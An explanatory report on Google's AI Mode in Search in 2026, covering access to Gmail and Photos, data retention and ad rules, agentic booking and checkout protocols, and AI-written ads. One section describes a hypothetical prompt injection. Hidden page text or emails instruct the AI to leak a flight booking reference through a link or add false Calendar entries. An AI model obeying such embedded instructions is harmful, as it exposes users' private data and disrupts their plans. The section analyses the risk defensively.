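Search might handle the packing question as follows. The system first determines whether the question needs private data, since it can answer general questions faster without it. The model then searches Gmail and finds a flight confirmation for Chicago in March. Another search finds a booking for a hotel with a pool, and the user's photos show them running by the lake on an earlier visit. Search looks up typical March weather on the web, presumably using the city and dates from the email. The list includes a windproof coat, swimwear and running shoes, though the user mentioned none of them.

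The example is invented, but Google's launch post, *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, gives a similar one in which AI Mode suggests coats for Chicago in March based on a flight confirmation and the user's favorite brands. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Mode Now Pulls From Your Calendar* reports that when iPullRank, a search marketing agency, gave AI Mode identical prompts from several test accounts in May, connecting Gmail changed which brands appeared. The test doesn't show whether the new brands suited anyone better.

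### How the packing list can go wrong

Venkatachary lists the kinds of mistakes Google has seen or expects. The table applies five of them to the Chicago trip.

| What the model finds | What it may infer | What may be true |
|---|---|---|
| A flight confirmation | The user is flying to Chicago | The user canceled and booked Miami instead |
| A receipt for ski goggles | The user skis | They were a birthday present for a brother |
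| Years of photos with a partner | Two people are traveling | The couple has divorced |
| Photos of a small child | The user's daughter is coming | The child is a niece |
| Registration for a marathon in May | The user wants running gear for every trip | The user is going to a funeral |

Emails and photos record what someone booked, bought or photographed, but often not what happened next. A canceled flight may leave a second email that the system could find, but a divorce might leave nothing in the mailbox that the model would detect. With shared accounts, the system can also attribute one family member's interests to another.

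An omission from the list is harder to spot than a wrong city, which the user would notice at once. According to Venkatachary, the model is meant to avoid making assumptions about sensitive matters such as health unless the user asks about them. That rule is reasonable, but it could leave medication off the list even when Gmail contains a pharmacy receipt. The user might still trust the list because it seems to take everything else about them into account.

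Users can correct AI Mode with a follow-up, such as "I canceled that flight", but the correction may not last. In one of Venkatachary's examples, someone tells the model that they don't usually eat steak and gets another steakhouse recommendation a week later. Venkatachary gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how often these errors happen.

### Who can use it

Google launched Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app on January 14, 2026, and added it to AI Mode in Search on January 22 (Android Authority, *Google Search now knows what you did last summer*, 2026). At first, the Search version was a Labs experiment in English for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. Google opened it to Americans without a subscription on March 17 (*Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). The May 19 expansion to nearly 200 countries and territories therefore mattered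 mainly to people outside the United States.

AI Mode was already available in more than 200 countries and territories, so a few places had it without Personal Intelligence. Google did not name them or give a reason in its May post. Mainland China, where the government has long blocked Google Search, was not on the list of supported places on November 1, according to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net, 2026). The list included Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

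Some users in supported countries can connect Gmail but not Google Photos. On its help page for connecting apps, Google says only that the Photos connection "isn't available in all regions". This may be because photo libraries contain faces, which some privacy laws protect more strictly than other data, but Google has not confirmed it. The feature is also limited to users aged 18 or over with personal accounts, not accounts run by employers or schools.

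Google added Calendar to AI Mode in mid-July, about two months after promising it "soon", and only in the United States at first. AI Mode could only look things up in Gmail and Photos, but it can also add events to Calendar, so a user could ask it to enter a flight and then suggest restaurants for a free evening.

Google has since given Search access to more sensitive data. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* on November 23 that AI Mode could now use Google Wallet to see a user's spending, for instance to suggest how to earn more credit card rewards. It has no access to the money itself. Connections to Google Drive and the Gemini app were due within weeks.

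### What Google keeps, and who may read it

Google stores activity from Search in Search Services History, a setting it introduced in 2026 to replace part of the older Web & App Activity. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the history can include queries, AI Mode's answers, uploaded images, voice recordings and data from connected apps. A detail from an email can therefore also be saved in the search history, and deleting the email doesn't delete that copy.

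Users choose how long Google keeps the history. According to Google's instructions for the older setting, they could have it deleted automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, or not at all, and Google told users by email that their earlier choice carries over. Google disconnects the data it uses for training from the user's account and keeps it for up to four years, so a summary of a hotel booking could presumably remain in the training data much longer than the three months a user chose for their history.

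Google's help page describes broader training than its launch post did. In the launch post, Google wrote that training was "contained to limited info, like specific prompts in AI Mode and the model's responses". According to the help page, Google does not train models directly on the whole inbox or photo library, but it does train them on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that AI Mode produces from emails and photos to answer questions. If an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email". A flight confirmation could easily be both. The launch post wasn't strictly false, since it gave prompts and responses only as examples, but few readers would have guessed that a complete email could be used for training.

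Human reviewers, including contractors, also read a subset of the data that AI Mode processes, which can include the same summaries and occasionally a complete email. Google says it first disconnects the material from the user's account and reduces the personal information in it. Reviewers may see text that a model has inferred from a user's photos, but they don't see the photos themselves except in cases of abuse or when the user sends feedback. Google advises people not to connect an app containing anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which, taken literally, rules out most people's email.

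Google Photos has its own stricter rules, but they stop applying to data that a user shares with Search. In its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, Google promises not to use personal data from Photos for ads or to train generative models outside Photos. It also says that once a user connects Photos to another Google service, that service's policies govern the data it receives.

Google changed its rule on ads on October 16. Its privacy policy still rules out personalized ads based on content from Gmail, Photos or Drive, but it now exempts data that people choose to share with a Google service that carries such ads, as they do when they connect Gmail to Search. Google says it won't base ads directly on the inbox or photo library, though Search may base them on its summaries, excerpts and inferences from that data. Advertisers don't get access to the apps, and Google excludes sensitive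 categories such as health and religion from ad targeting. According to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026), this appears to be the first time Google's policy has let the contents of an inbox influence ads, even indirectly, since the company stopped scanning Gmail for ads in 2017.

### How to disconnect

Users can disconnect Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, and Google Photos separately. In their Google Account, they open "Data & privacy", then "Personalization settings", then the page for managing Personalized Recommendations in Search services. The controls are under "Connected Content Apps".

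Disconnecting stops Search from retrieving anything new, but Google can still use what it has already saved, including for ads. To remove that data, users also have to delete it from Search Services History. Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, notes that the Gemini app has its own connection, so someone who disconnects Search can still ask Gemini about their email. Shah adds that Google doesn't use that data from Gemini for ads.

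When a user turns off Search Services History, Google stops saving new activity to the account and stops training generative models on it, unless the user sends feedback. It can keep using older history that the user hasn't deleted. In April, Google required users to have Web & App Activity on before connecting their apps. If the same condition applies to Search Services History, nobody can use Personal Intelligence without letting Google save their searches.

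Personalized Recommendations is a separate, broader switch. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that it controls whether Search tailors results and AI answers to a person's account information and past activity. Google initially set both switches based on each user's earlier settings, so they may already be on for someone who has never opened the new menus.

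### Is it enough that users opt in?

Google's main answer to privacy concerns is that connecting an app is "strictly opt-in", and people who never connect one can still use AI Mode. This is a good answer to the fear that Google has started reading everyone's mail to answer searches, but it is less convincing for people who did connect their apps.

The published objections come mostly from journalists and security companies. anoni.net, a community based in Taiwan, looked for public responses to the new ads rule from advocacy groups and data protection authorities and had found none by November 1. *Google's AI Search can now read your Gmail and Photos*, from the security company Bitdefender, objects that the feature gives AI systems access to much more personal data. Fortune (2026) raised similar concerns about the version in the Gemini app, which could expose bank notifications or places a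 person has visited, especially if someone broke into the account. An intruder could read the mail anyway, but would get through ten years of it much faster with an assistant that summarizes it.

A person who connected Gmail in March, before the October change, did so while Google's policy still ruled out ads based on the contents of their email. Shah argues that most people wouldn't have accepted the ads exception if Google had asked them. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*, says people may be happy for Google to use an email to answer a question but not to choose an ad. A single connection covers both uses. It also gives all of Google's Search services, including Maps, Shopping, News and Translate, access to the connected data, even though the user may have wanted help only in AI Mode.

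Opting in also lets Search summarize information about people who haven't agreed to it, such as a friend who emails the user about an illness or appears in the user's vacation photos. Google lets users connect or disconnect Gmail as a whole but doesn't seem to let them exclude one correspondent, so they could avoid this only by leaving the app unconnected.

### Hidden instructions in web pages

Reading private mail and public web pages for the same answer creates a security weakness that neither source creates alone. A language model receives the user's question, the emails and the web extracts as text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell information from commands. Prompt injection could therefore expose private mail, as well as put a false login form on a generated page.

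Suppose a page about Chicago weather contains a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI model to find the user's flight booking reference and add it to the end of a link. If the model followed the instruction, the packing list might include a harmless-looking link to a "full checklist". Clicking it would send the reference to the attacker's website, and with many airlines that reference and a surname are enough to change a booking.

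For the attack to work, Search would have to choose the page, pass the hidden text to the model and display the altered link, and the user would have to click it. Google could block the last steps by refusing to show any web address that isn't already in its index. An instruction on the page to recommend a certain brand of coat would be harder to block, because the answer would look normal.

Hostile instructions could come from an email as well as a web page, because anyone who knows a user's Gmail address can send them a message. Access to Calendar increases the potential harm because AI Mode can create entries as well as read them. A model that followed a malicious instruction could add a false departure time, and the user might miss their flight.

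Venkatachary writes that Google has "done work to increase resistance to prompt injections" and has improved protection against misuse through cyberattacks, but does not describe the methods or give test results. The paper also cites encryption, which protects stored emails and data moving between Google's systems. Encryption does not stop instructions hidden in an email, because the system has to decrypt the email before the model can read it.

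## How does Search book, telephone and shop for a user?

Search can look for an available restaurant table, phone a hair salon to ask about prices and take payment for a pair of shoes. The user usually still makes the final commitment by finishing the booking on another website, calling the salon back or tapping to pay.

### Booking through partners

In Google's karaoke room example, Search leaves booking and payment to a provider, as the older booking service does, according to PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026). Users agree to the price and cancellation terms on the provider's page, so they should check them there. Someone else may take the room while they are reading Google's answer.

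This arrangement depends on which platforms cooperate. Restaurant booking reached the United Kingdom in April 2026 with eight local partners, PPC Land reported. A restaurant that uses none of them could have empty tables that don't appear in Search.

Google plans to let users book hotels "right from AI Mode" and order food delivery from a conversation in Google Maps. It announced both services the day after the overhaul, in *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), and said they would arrive "in the coming months". *Universal Commerce Protocol* (Handa, 2026), a set of slides from a Google employee, lists Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton, Marriott, DoorDash and Uber Eats among the protocol's supporters. Google does not appear to have announced the launch of either service by early December.

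### Calls to businesses

Many small businesses don't publish their prices or take bookings online, so Google phones them. Someone who searches for a pet groomer or a car mechanic can tap "Have AI check pricing" and fill in a form about the job and the date. Google then calls several nearby businesses and emails the user their quotes. According to Google's help page, this takes about 30 minutes. If Google can't reach any of the businesses, it sends a list of others to try. The price check "will not create a booking", so the user has to contact the chosen business.

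On a separate page for businesses, Google describes calls to book appointments and to check restaurant waiting times and product stock. For an appointment, the user gives details such as the service and preferred time before Google calls. The user therefore has to decide earlier than with a price check, without knowing what the business will offer. If a salon has nothing at 4:00 but could do 5:30, Google needs to know whether the user would accept the later time, and it doesn't explain on the page how it handles this.

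Google says it tells businesses that the call is from Google and why it is calling. In its sample scripts, the caller says that it is an automated service and that Google is recording the call. One script refers to "the current health situation", so the scripts seem to date from the pandemic, and today's wording may differ. Google may give the business the customer's name, but it won't ask the business to pay or sign up for a service.

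In May, Google promised the expanded calling service to everyone in the United States. But on its page for businesses, it excludes Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska without giving a reason. State laws on automated calls may explain the exclusions. In March, Google also limited the price check to signed-in adults using English.

A business that wants no further calls must opt out, either by telling the caller "Please stop calling my business" or by changing the settings in its Business Profile, the listing that appears in Search and Maps. It may still get occasional calls from people at Google. Opting out has not always worked. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Turns On Assistant Calls For Local Businesses After Opting Out* (2019) reported that a consultant had turned off an earlier version of the calls for about 200 locations and later found them all switched on again.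 This may no longer happen.

Some businesses now use AI to answer the phone, so one automated system may talk to another. *Google Business Profile*, a guide from Slang AI, which sells such a service, advises clients to turn off Google's calls because a mismatched answer could put wrong details on their listing. The advice concerns calls to check things like opening hours, but a price check could fail in the same way. If a groomer's AI read from last year's price list, the user would get an email with an outdated quote that looked as reliable as the others.

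### One purchase, step by step

Google launched the Universal Cart in Search and the Gemini app in the United States on October 15, 2026 (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*). It had promised the cart for the summer.

The user describes the grinder they want in AI Mode, and Google looks for matches in its Shopping Graph. A matching grinder gets a Buy button only if the store has marked it as eligible for checkout on Google. Google's guide for merchants, *Prepare your Merchant Center account*, bars stores from marking refurbished and used goods, pre-orders, subscriptions, personalized items, medicines, alcohol and anything sold without a right of return as eligible. So a refurbished grinder at half the price could be the best deal but have no Buy button.

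**Checking price and stock.** Once the grinder is in the cart, Google tracks its price, shows the price history and sends an alert if a sold-out model comes back in stock. According to Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026), the cart can also use Google Wallet, where people store cards and loyalty memberships, to suggest the best way to pay. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search* that the cart applies available promo codes too. If the grinder sells out between the alert and the purchase, the data Google exchanges with the store's system at checkout should show that.

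**Authorizing payment.** The user can pay inside the cart with Google Pay, using a saved card and address. The other method moves the cart's contents to the store's website, where the user pays. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) calls this a one-way handoff. Stores decide which methods to support, so the user may not get a choice.

**Placing the order.** The store receives the order and remains the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale. It also sends the confirmation and provides support. A cart with products from three stores therefore involves three sellers.

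If the grinder turns out to be noisy and the user wants to return it, they deal with the store. Google requires stores to supply the cost of a return, the deadline and a link to the full policy, and refers to the policy on the checkout screen. The order confirmation has a "Contact Merchant" link.

Google's agentic checkout, launched in November 2025, lets users wait for a lower price. The user sets a target, such as $95, and confirms the purchase once the price drops to that level, according to PPC Land's *Google's Universal Cart wants to follow you everywhere you shop* (2026). Google's agent then buys the product on the store's own website. PPC Land's *Google's UCP checkout help page is finally here* (2026) distinguishes agentic checkout from checkout in AI Mode and Gemini, where the purchase takes place inside Google's products.

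### The standards behind the checkout

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shared language for AI agents and stores. Each agent and each store can build its side once, so connecting five shopping agents to 1,000 stores would take 1,005 integrations instead of 5,000.

Stores don't all sell in the same way, so each one publishes a profile of what it supports. An agent has a profile too, and the store and agent use the functions they both support. According to Handa, the standard's January 2026 release covered checkout, payment and orders. Product catalogs, carts and linked customer accounts followed in April, and loyalty programs and local fulfillment in August.

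The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to prove that a person authorized what an agent bought. Card payment systems were built on the assumption that a person clicks "buy." When an agent does it instead, the bank and the store can't easily tell whether the cardholder agreed, and AP2's designers argue that this leaves it unclear who is liable.

AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records that nobody can alter without detection. PayPal explains that when the user is present, the store signs the cart to guarantee that it will fulfill the order, and the user signs to approve it. The current AP2 specification links a mandate for the order's contents to one for the payment, and adds receipts that either side can use in a dispute.

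AP2 can also work when the user is absent. The user signs limits in advance, such as permitted stores, products and spending, and the agent may buy only within them. This option arrived in April 2026 and could let an agent buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, according to The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* (2026). Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops secure login standards.

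A purchase through UCP can use AP2 but doesn't have to. In May, Google said it would bring AP2 to its products over the coming months, starting with Gemini Spark, not the Universal Cart.

### Who bears a mistaken order?

If the store sends the wrong grinder, the store is responsible, just as it would be for an order on its own website. Responsibility is harder to settle if the AI chooses the wrong grinder and the user approves it without noticing. The user is then on record as agreeing to buy that model, so they would probably have to rely on the store's return policy and might have to pay for shipping. Google limits the damage by banning items without a right of return.

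Mistakes are harder to settle when the agent buys something without a human present. If the user set a limit of $150 and the agent spent $190, the signed limit would support the user's complaint. But an agent asked to buy any grinder under $150 from two named stores could choose one with a European plug for a kitchen in Ohio. That purchase would be useless to the user even though it met every signed condition.

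Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* quotes AP2 on how such disputes would be settled. A card network or other adjudicator would use the signed records to decide whether the user, merchant or card issuer was liable. The agent would be liable only if it had made a wrong "load-bearing decision". Choosing the wrong plug might count as one, but the user would have to show that choosing a suitable plug was the agent's job. AP2 is a technical standard, so its records can serve as evidence, but it does not replace consumer law or the card networks' rules. In its May post, Google did not offer to reimburse users for an agent's mistakes.

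### Which stores joined, and why Amazon held back

Google developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and more than 20 other companies endorsed it in January. At the October launch, the cart worked with Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair and many stores that use Shopify. The list includes major retailers, but coverage is not universal. In September, Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* still described checkout as an early-access program for selected merchants.

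Stores have a defensive reason to adopt the new checkout, since PPC Land warned that those without it might be missing from an increasingly prominent way to buy. It also cited a 2025 survey in which only 12% of consumers had used an AI chatbot to research products, so merchants were preparing for demand that mostly did not exist yet.

Modern Retail's *Amazon joins Google-backed shopping effort, suggesting a shift in AI strategy* (2026) noted that Amazon was the most prominent company missing in January. Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) announced that Amazon joined the council that steers the standard on April 24, along with Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe. The seat gives Amazon influence over the rules but does not put its products in Google's cart, and Google did not name Amazon among the cart's merchants in October.

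In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its store. The following month its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that few customers shopped through outside agents because the experience was "still not great" and no more convenient than going directly to a retailer (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Jassy expects Amazon to work with general-purpose agents eventually, but wants its own assistant to be the main one people use in its store.

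Convenience is probably not the only reason. Amazon sells advertising in its store, and shoppers who send an agent see fewer of those ads. But Jassy denied that outside agents had caused that quarter's disappointing growth in ad revenue.

### Compared with OpenAI and Amazon

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. Its personal agents, called dots, find the products and fill in the order. The user then reviews the items and total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The agent receives a payment token, not the card number. OpenAI wants users to eventually delegate more of the process.

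OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says businesses can accept the wallet with their existing systems, provided they don't block agents or mistake them for fraud. The wallet could work at stores that have never adopted UCP, but a store that objects could shut it out, as Amazon did with Muse.

This was OpenAI's second attempt at checkout. The company had introduced Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout. Shoppers who could pay inside ChatGPT completed a purchase about a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's website, according to Albu's *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026).

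That is the most useful sales result available, though people who click through to a store may already be more determined to buy. Walmart concluded that it should keep payment in its own system. It put its assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT on those terms and planned to do the same in Gemini. Google's option to transfer a cart to the store suits retailers that want to handle payment themselves.

Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, works inside a single store but has the customer's purchase history, address and payment details from the start. It can also handle tasks after the sale, such as tracking a refund or changing a delivery, according to Sood's *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (2026). The service reached Canada in November, according to MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026). Amazon says more than 400 million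 customers used it in a year, and that American users spend 50% more per order than other customers. Customers may use the assistant mainly for expensive purchases, so the second figure doesn't show that it makes them spend more.

Google does not seem to have published comparable figures for the Universal Cart, or said how many of its bookings succeed or how many of its phone quotes are correct.

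### Where the features work

The table shows what had launched by early December 2026, according to Google's pages and the reports above.

| Feature | Available in | Promised next |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant booking through partners | Countries including the US and UK | No country named in the May announcement |
| Calls to businesses for customers | US, except five states | No country named |
| Universal Cart | US, in Search and the Gemini app | YouTube and Gmail |
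| Checkout with Google Pay through UCP | US, at selected merchants | Canada and Australia, then the UK |
| Hotel booking in AI Mode | Apparently not launched | "In the coming months", as of May |
| Food delivery orders in Google Maps | Apparently not launched | "In the coming months", as of May |

Google has not included the European Union in its plans for the cart. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search* (Constantin, 2026) links this to an €890 million fine the European Commission imposed on Google in July, including €460 million for favoring its own services in shopping and other results. A Google cart inside Google's results could attract the same objection. Google has not confirmed that this is why it left the EU out.

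## How are ads placed in AI answers, and what do they earn?

Google now uses its Gemini models to write parts of some ads to suit the user's question, and it matches ads to the AI answer as well as to the user's words. Searches in AI Mode still bring in less advertising revenue than ordinary ones. In October 2026 Google named this as one reason growth in Search revenue had slowed from 19% to 12% in two quarters.

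### The formats Google announced in May

AI Overviews carried ads before the overhaul. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), published a day after the overhaul, describes two new formats for AI Mode, two for the ordinary results page, and an expanded trial of special offers.

A Conversational Discovery ad presents a product as an answer to the user's question. In Google's example, someone asks AI Mode how to make their house smell like a spa or a rainy forest without much upkeep. The response gives advice and can include an ad for a scent diffuser, with text from Gemini about the features that suit the request.

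A Highlighted Answer is a paid entry in a list of recommendations. If someone asks AI Mode for the best language apps for a trip, one of the apps it lists can be an ad. Google says it will label both formats "Sponsored". The sample screens in Practical Ecommerce's *Takeaways on Google’s New AI Ad Features* show the label on a Pura diffuser, a Duolingo result and a Wayfair bedding deal.

The ad label matters more in a list of recommendations than it did on the old results page, where ads had their own slots and regular users could learn to skip them. An advertised app probably seems more credible when it is listed among unpaid ones, and a user who skims the names may miss the label. Google does not appear to have published a test of how many people notice it.

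| Format | Where it appears | What Gemini produces | What the advertiser supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Discovery ad | Within an AI Mode answer | Ad text for that question and an explanation of the product | Product information, images and wording |
| Highlighted Answer | In AI Mode's list of recommendations | An explanation of the product | Images and wording |
| AI-powered Shopping ad | On the results page | An explanation of why the product may suit the shopper | Product listings |
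| Business Agent for Leads | Inside an ad on the results page | Replies in a chat | A website for the replies to draw on |
| Direct Offer | Within an AI Mode answer | A deal, such as a bundle of products | Promotions, eligible products and limits |

Business Agent for Leads replaces the form people fill in to ask a company to contact them. A student comparing universities can click "Chat" in an ad and ask about courses before leaving any personal details. PPC Land reports that Google opened a test version to English-language accounts in the United States.

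Google had been testing Direct Offers since January 2026 with brands such as Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal. In May, it added checkout for stores that use the Universal Commerce Protocol and said travel companies, including Booking and Expedia, would soon be able to place offers in conversations about trips.

Google calls the text in the two AI Mode formats an "independent AI explainer" and says it builds trust. The explainer is partly independent of the advertiser, because Gemini writes it and the advertiser can't simply insert a slogan. But Google earns money from the ad, and it describes the similar text in Shopping ads as "highlighting why your product may be the right choice". Text that gives only reasons to buy is advertising, even if the advertiser didn't write it. If the diffuser needs an expensive refill every month, an independent reviewer would mention it, but Google has not said whether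 its explainers will include such drawbacks.

The advertiser also takes a risk. If Gemini writes that a diffuser can scent a whole apartment when it can barely scent a bathroom, the disappointed customer will probably complain to the manufacturer.

Google cited a survey to support the new ad formats, in which 75% of people reported making faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for Google in December 2025 among 13,189 online shoppers who already used AI Overviews or AI Mode for shopping. People who had tried these features and disliked them were less likely to be included. The survey also predates the new ads, so it can't show whether people find them helpful.

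### How Google matches an ad to a long question

In a traditional search campaign, the advertiser chooses keywords, such as "scent diffuser", and bids to appear when someone searches for them. Google's 27-word spa question doesn't include the word "diffuser". The manufacturer would have to guess that people describe its product as a way to make a house smell like a forest.

AI Max looks for relevant searches beyond the advertiser's own list and tends to bid on keywords the advertiser would not have targeted, according to AdExchanger's *Google Shakes Off Its Troubles And Outperforms On Revenue Yet Again*. Google tells advertisers to use AI Max or Performance Max to take full advantage of the new formats. Performance Max is an automated campaign type that spreads one budget across Google's services.

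Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, said on a company podcast in October that Google matches ads to "both the query and the content of the AI response" (Rijo, 2026, *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*).

For the spa question, AI Mode might suggest a diffuser, a pot of simmering herbs and a few houseplants. The user never typed "diffuser", but Google can compare both the question and the answer with advertisers' product information and find that a low-maintenance diffuser fits. Gemini then writes text about, say, how long a refill lasts, because the user asked for little upkeep. Google has not published the process in this much detail, so the order of the steps is an inference.

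This kind of matching gives advertisers a stake in what the unpaid answer recommends. If AI Mode recommends only opening the windows and washing the curtains, the diffuser becomes a weaker match. Google can also sell more ads beside an answer that names things people can buy. There is no published evidence that this incentive affects what the model writes, but an outsider would find such an effect hard to detect.

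Advertisers can influence which searches their ads match without choosing every keyword. Marvin pointed retailers to six optional fields for product data, which give Google more details to compare with a question that has several conditions. A tool called AI Brief lets advertisers set guidelines for their brand, their message and the searches they want to match, according to WrittenlyHub's *Google Marketing Live 2026 Just Put AI in Charge of Ads*. Guidelines give advertisers less certainty than a keyword list because Google has to interpret them. If a hotel asks AI Max to reach "people planning a quiet weekend", for example, Google decides which searches fit that description.

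Google also used the podcast to persuade advertisers that the way people search had changed. Shivani Mohan, a Google vice president who leads research on how people use Search, repeated Google's figures on longer questions and on searches with images or voice. Rijo points out that the figure for images and voice, which Google published in May, covered only AI Mode in the United States. An advertiser who applied it to all searches would overestimate how many customers search this way.

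### More countries and ads on follow-up questions

AI Mode had ads only in the United States until October 28, 2026, when Google extended them to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. It planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom by the end of the year (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). According to Sood (2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*), Google promised users in the new countries clear labels to separate ads from ordinary recommendations.

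Google announced "multiturn" ads in the United States, which appear with answers to follow-up questions. Schwartz (2026, *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*) found them working on November 6, when a single conversation showed a row of sponsored phones after one question and a row of sponsored phone cases after another. Rijo (2026, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*) reported ads as late as the fourth question.

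Follow-up questions are valuable to Google because they can reveal a second purchase. When someone who has chosen a phone asks about cases, a different company may want to advertise. By the fourth question, Google may also know the user's budget and favorite color. But the user also sees more ads in one conversation, and may find them harder to ignore when each answer depends on the last.

### What advertisers object to

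Advertisers in the United States can't keep their campaigns out of AI Mode. The same is true in ten more countries, where the rule covers Search, Shopping and Performance Max campaigns (Rijo, 2026, *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode*).

This matters when clicks differ in value. Suppose a furniture store makes $5 from an average click on the results page but $1 from one in AI Mode, because people there are still deciding whether they want a sofa. The store would want to bid less in AI Mode or stay out of it. If it has to make one bid for both, it may overpay for AI Mode clicks or lose some of the more valuable clicks on the results page.

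Google also doesn't report results for each turn of a conversation, so the store can't see whether its sales came from ads beside the first answer or the fourth. It would need to know this before deciding whether follow-up ads are worth buying.

Google's public replies mostly concern relevance. Marvin's explanation of matching suggests that an ad in AI Mode should fit the user's needs better than an ad matched to a few keywords, and AI Brief gives advertisers some say in the matching. Neither lets the furniture store measure how its ads perform at each turn of an AI Mode conversation, or opt out of AI Mode. Google has a commercial reason to refuse an opt-out, since a new format with few advertisers would have less competition for each slot and lower prices.

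Another complaint is about invalid clicks, which come from bots, fraud or accidents. In October, Search Engine Journal promoted a guide for retailers alongside Southern's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026). According to the promotion, invalid traffic on AI Max search campaigns had doubled to 5.28%. At that rate, a retailer who spent $10,000 on equally priced clicks would have paid $528 for invalid ones, before any refund from Google.

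The figure is weak evidence because it comes from marketing material that gave no sample size and left unclear whether the count excluded clicks Google had already declined to charge for. Google does not appear to have replied. The suspicion is still reasonable, since a system that searches for new places to show ads will probably find some bad ones.

Some advertisers have cut their spending. Marshall Evans, who places search ads for small businesses, told The New York Times that AI now took up "such a large amount of the search results". He was spending $500 a month on search ads for one client, down from $2,000 a month a year earlier, and had moved money to Reddit and the streaming service Tubi. *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) cites the interview and concludes that fewer people are seeing and clicking on Google's ads. Google's own totals contradict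 the claim about clicks, since paid clicks were still rising in the third quarter. Cuts like the one Evans made could be typical of small businesses and still have little effect on the total.

### How Search revenue slowed in 2026

Pichai reported on the earnings calls that Search revenue grew 19% year on year in the first quarter and 17% in the second. In the third quarter it grew 12%, to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua. Analysts had expected about $1.6 billion more.

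Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave four reasons for the slowdown between the second and third quarters. He called currency movements the largest. Some retailers in Asia had reduced their advertising after the European Union ended a customs exemption for cheap imports, and media companies' spending had returned to normal after the football World Cup. The fourth reason was AI Mode, where searches were growing quickly but "lower monetization" had affected revenue. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, added that Google was now comparing itself with a strong period in 2025.

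Some reports left out most of this list. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) quotes an article in The Register that attributes the slowdown to AI Mode alone, and Landymore does the same.

The size of each effect is harder to establish than the ranking. In *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, Forrester (2026) estimates that currency accounts for one or two of the five points of growth lost since the second quarter. Alphabet doesn't publish a currency-adjusted figure for Search, so the estimate uses the currency effect on the whole company. Currency added about a point to Alphabet's growth in the second quarter and slightly reduced it in the third. Forrester discloses that he runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but anyone can repeat his calculation from Alphabet's reports.

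His estimate also puts a rough limit on AI Mode's effect. If currency was the largest cause and took away at most two points, AI Mode can't have taken away more than two points, or about $1.1 billion of Search revenue a quarter. This limit applies only to the change between the two quarters, and AI Mode may already have been holding revenue back in the spring.

On October 29, the day after the results, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% to $283.82, their worst day since the company went public in 2004 (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). Investors were not reacting to AI Mode alone. Alphabet had also spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other long-term investments, more than twice as much as a year earlier. After that spending, $9.1 billion more cash went out than came in, compared with the gap of about $2.7 billion that analysts had expected.

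Landymore also cites the alarming but correct statistic that Search fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. This happened because Google Cloud's revenue doubled. If Cloud had grown by 12%, as Search did, Search would still have brought in about 56% of the total.

### What the click figures show

Alphabet's quarterly filing splits the growth in Search revenue into changes in clicks and prices. In the third quarter, paid clicks rose 8% and the average cost per click rose 4%, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together, these imply revenue growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12), which matches the figure Google reported.

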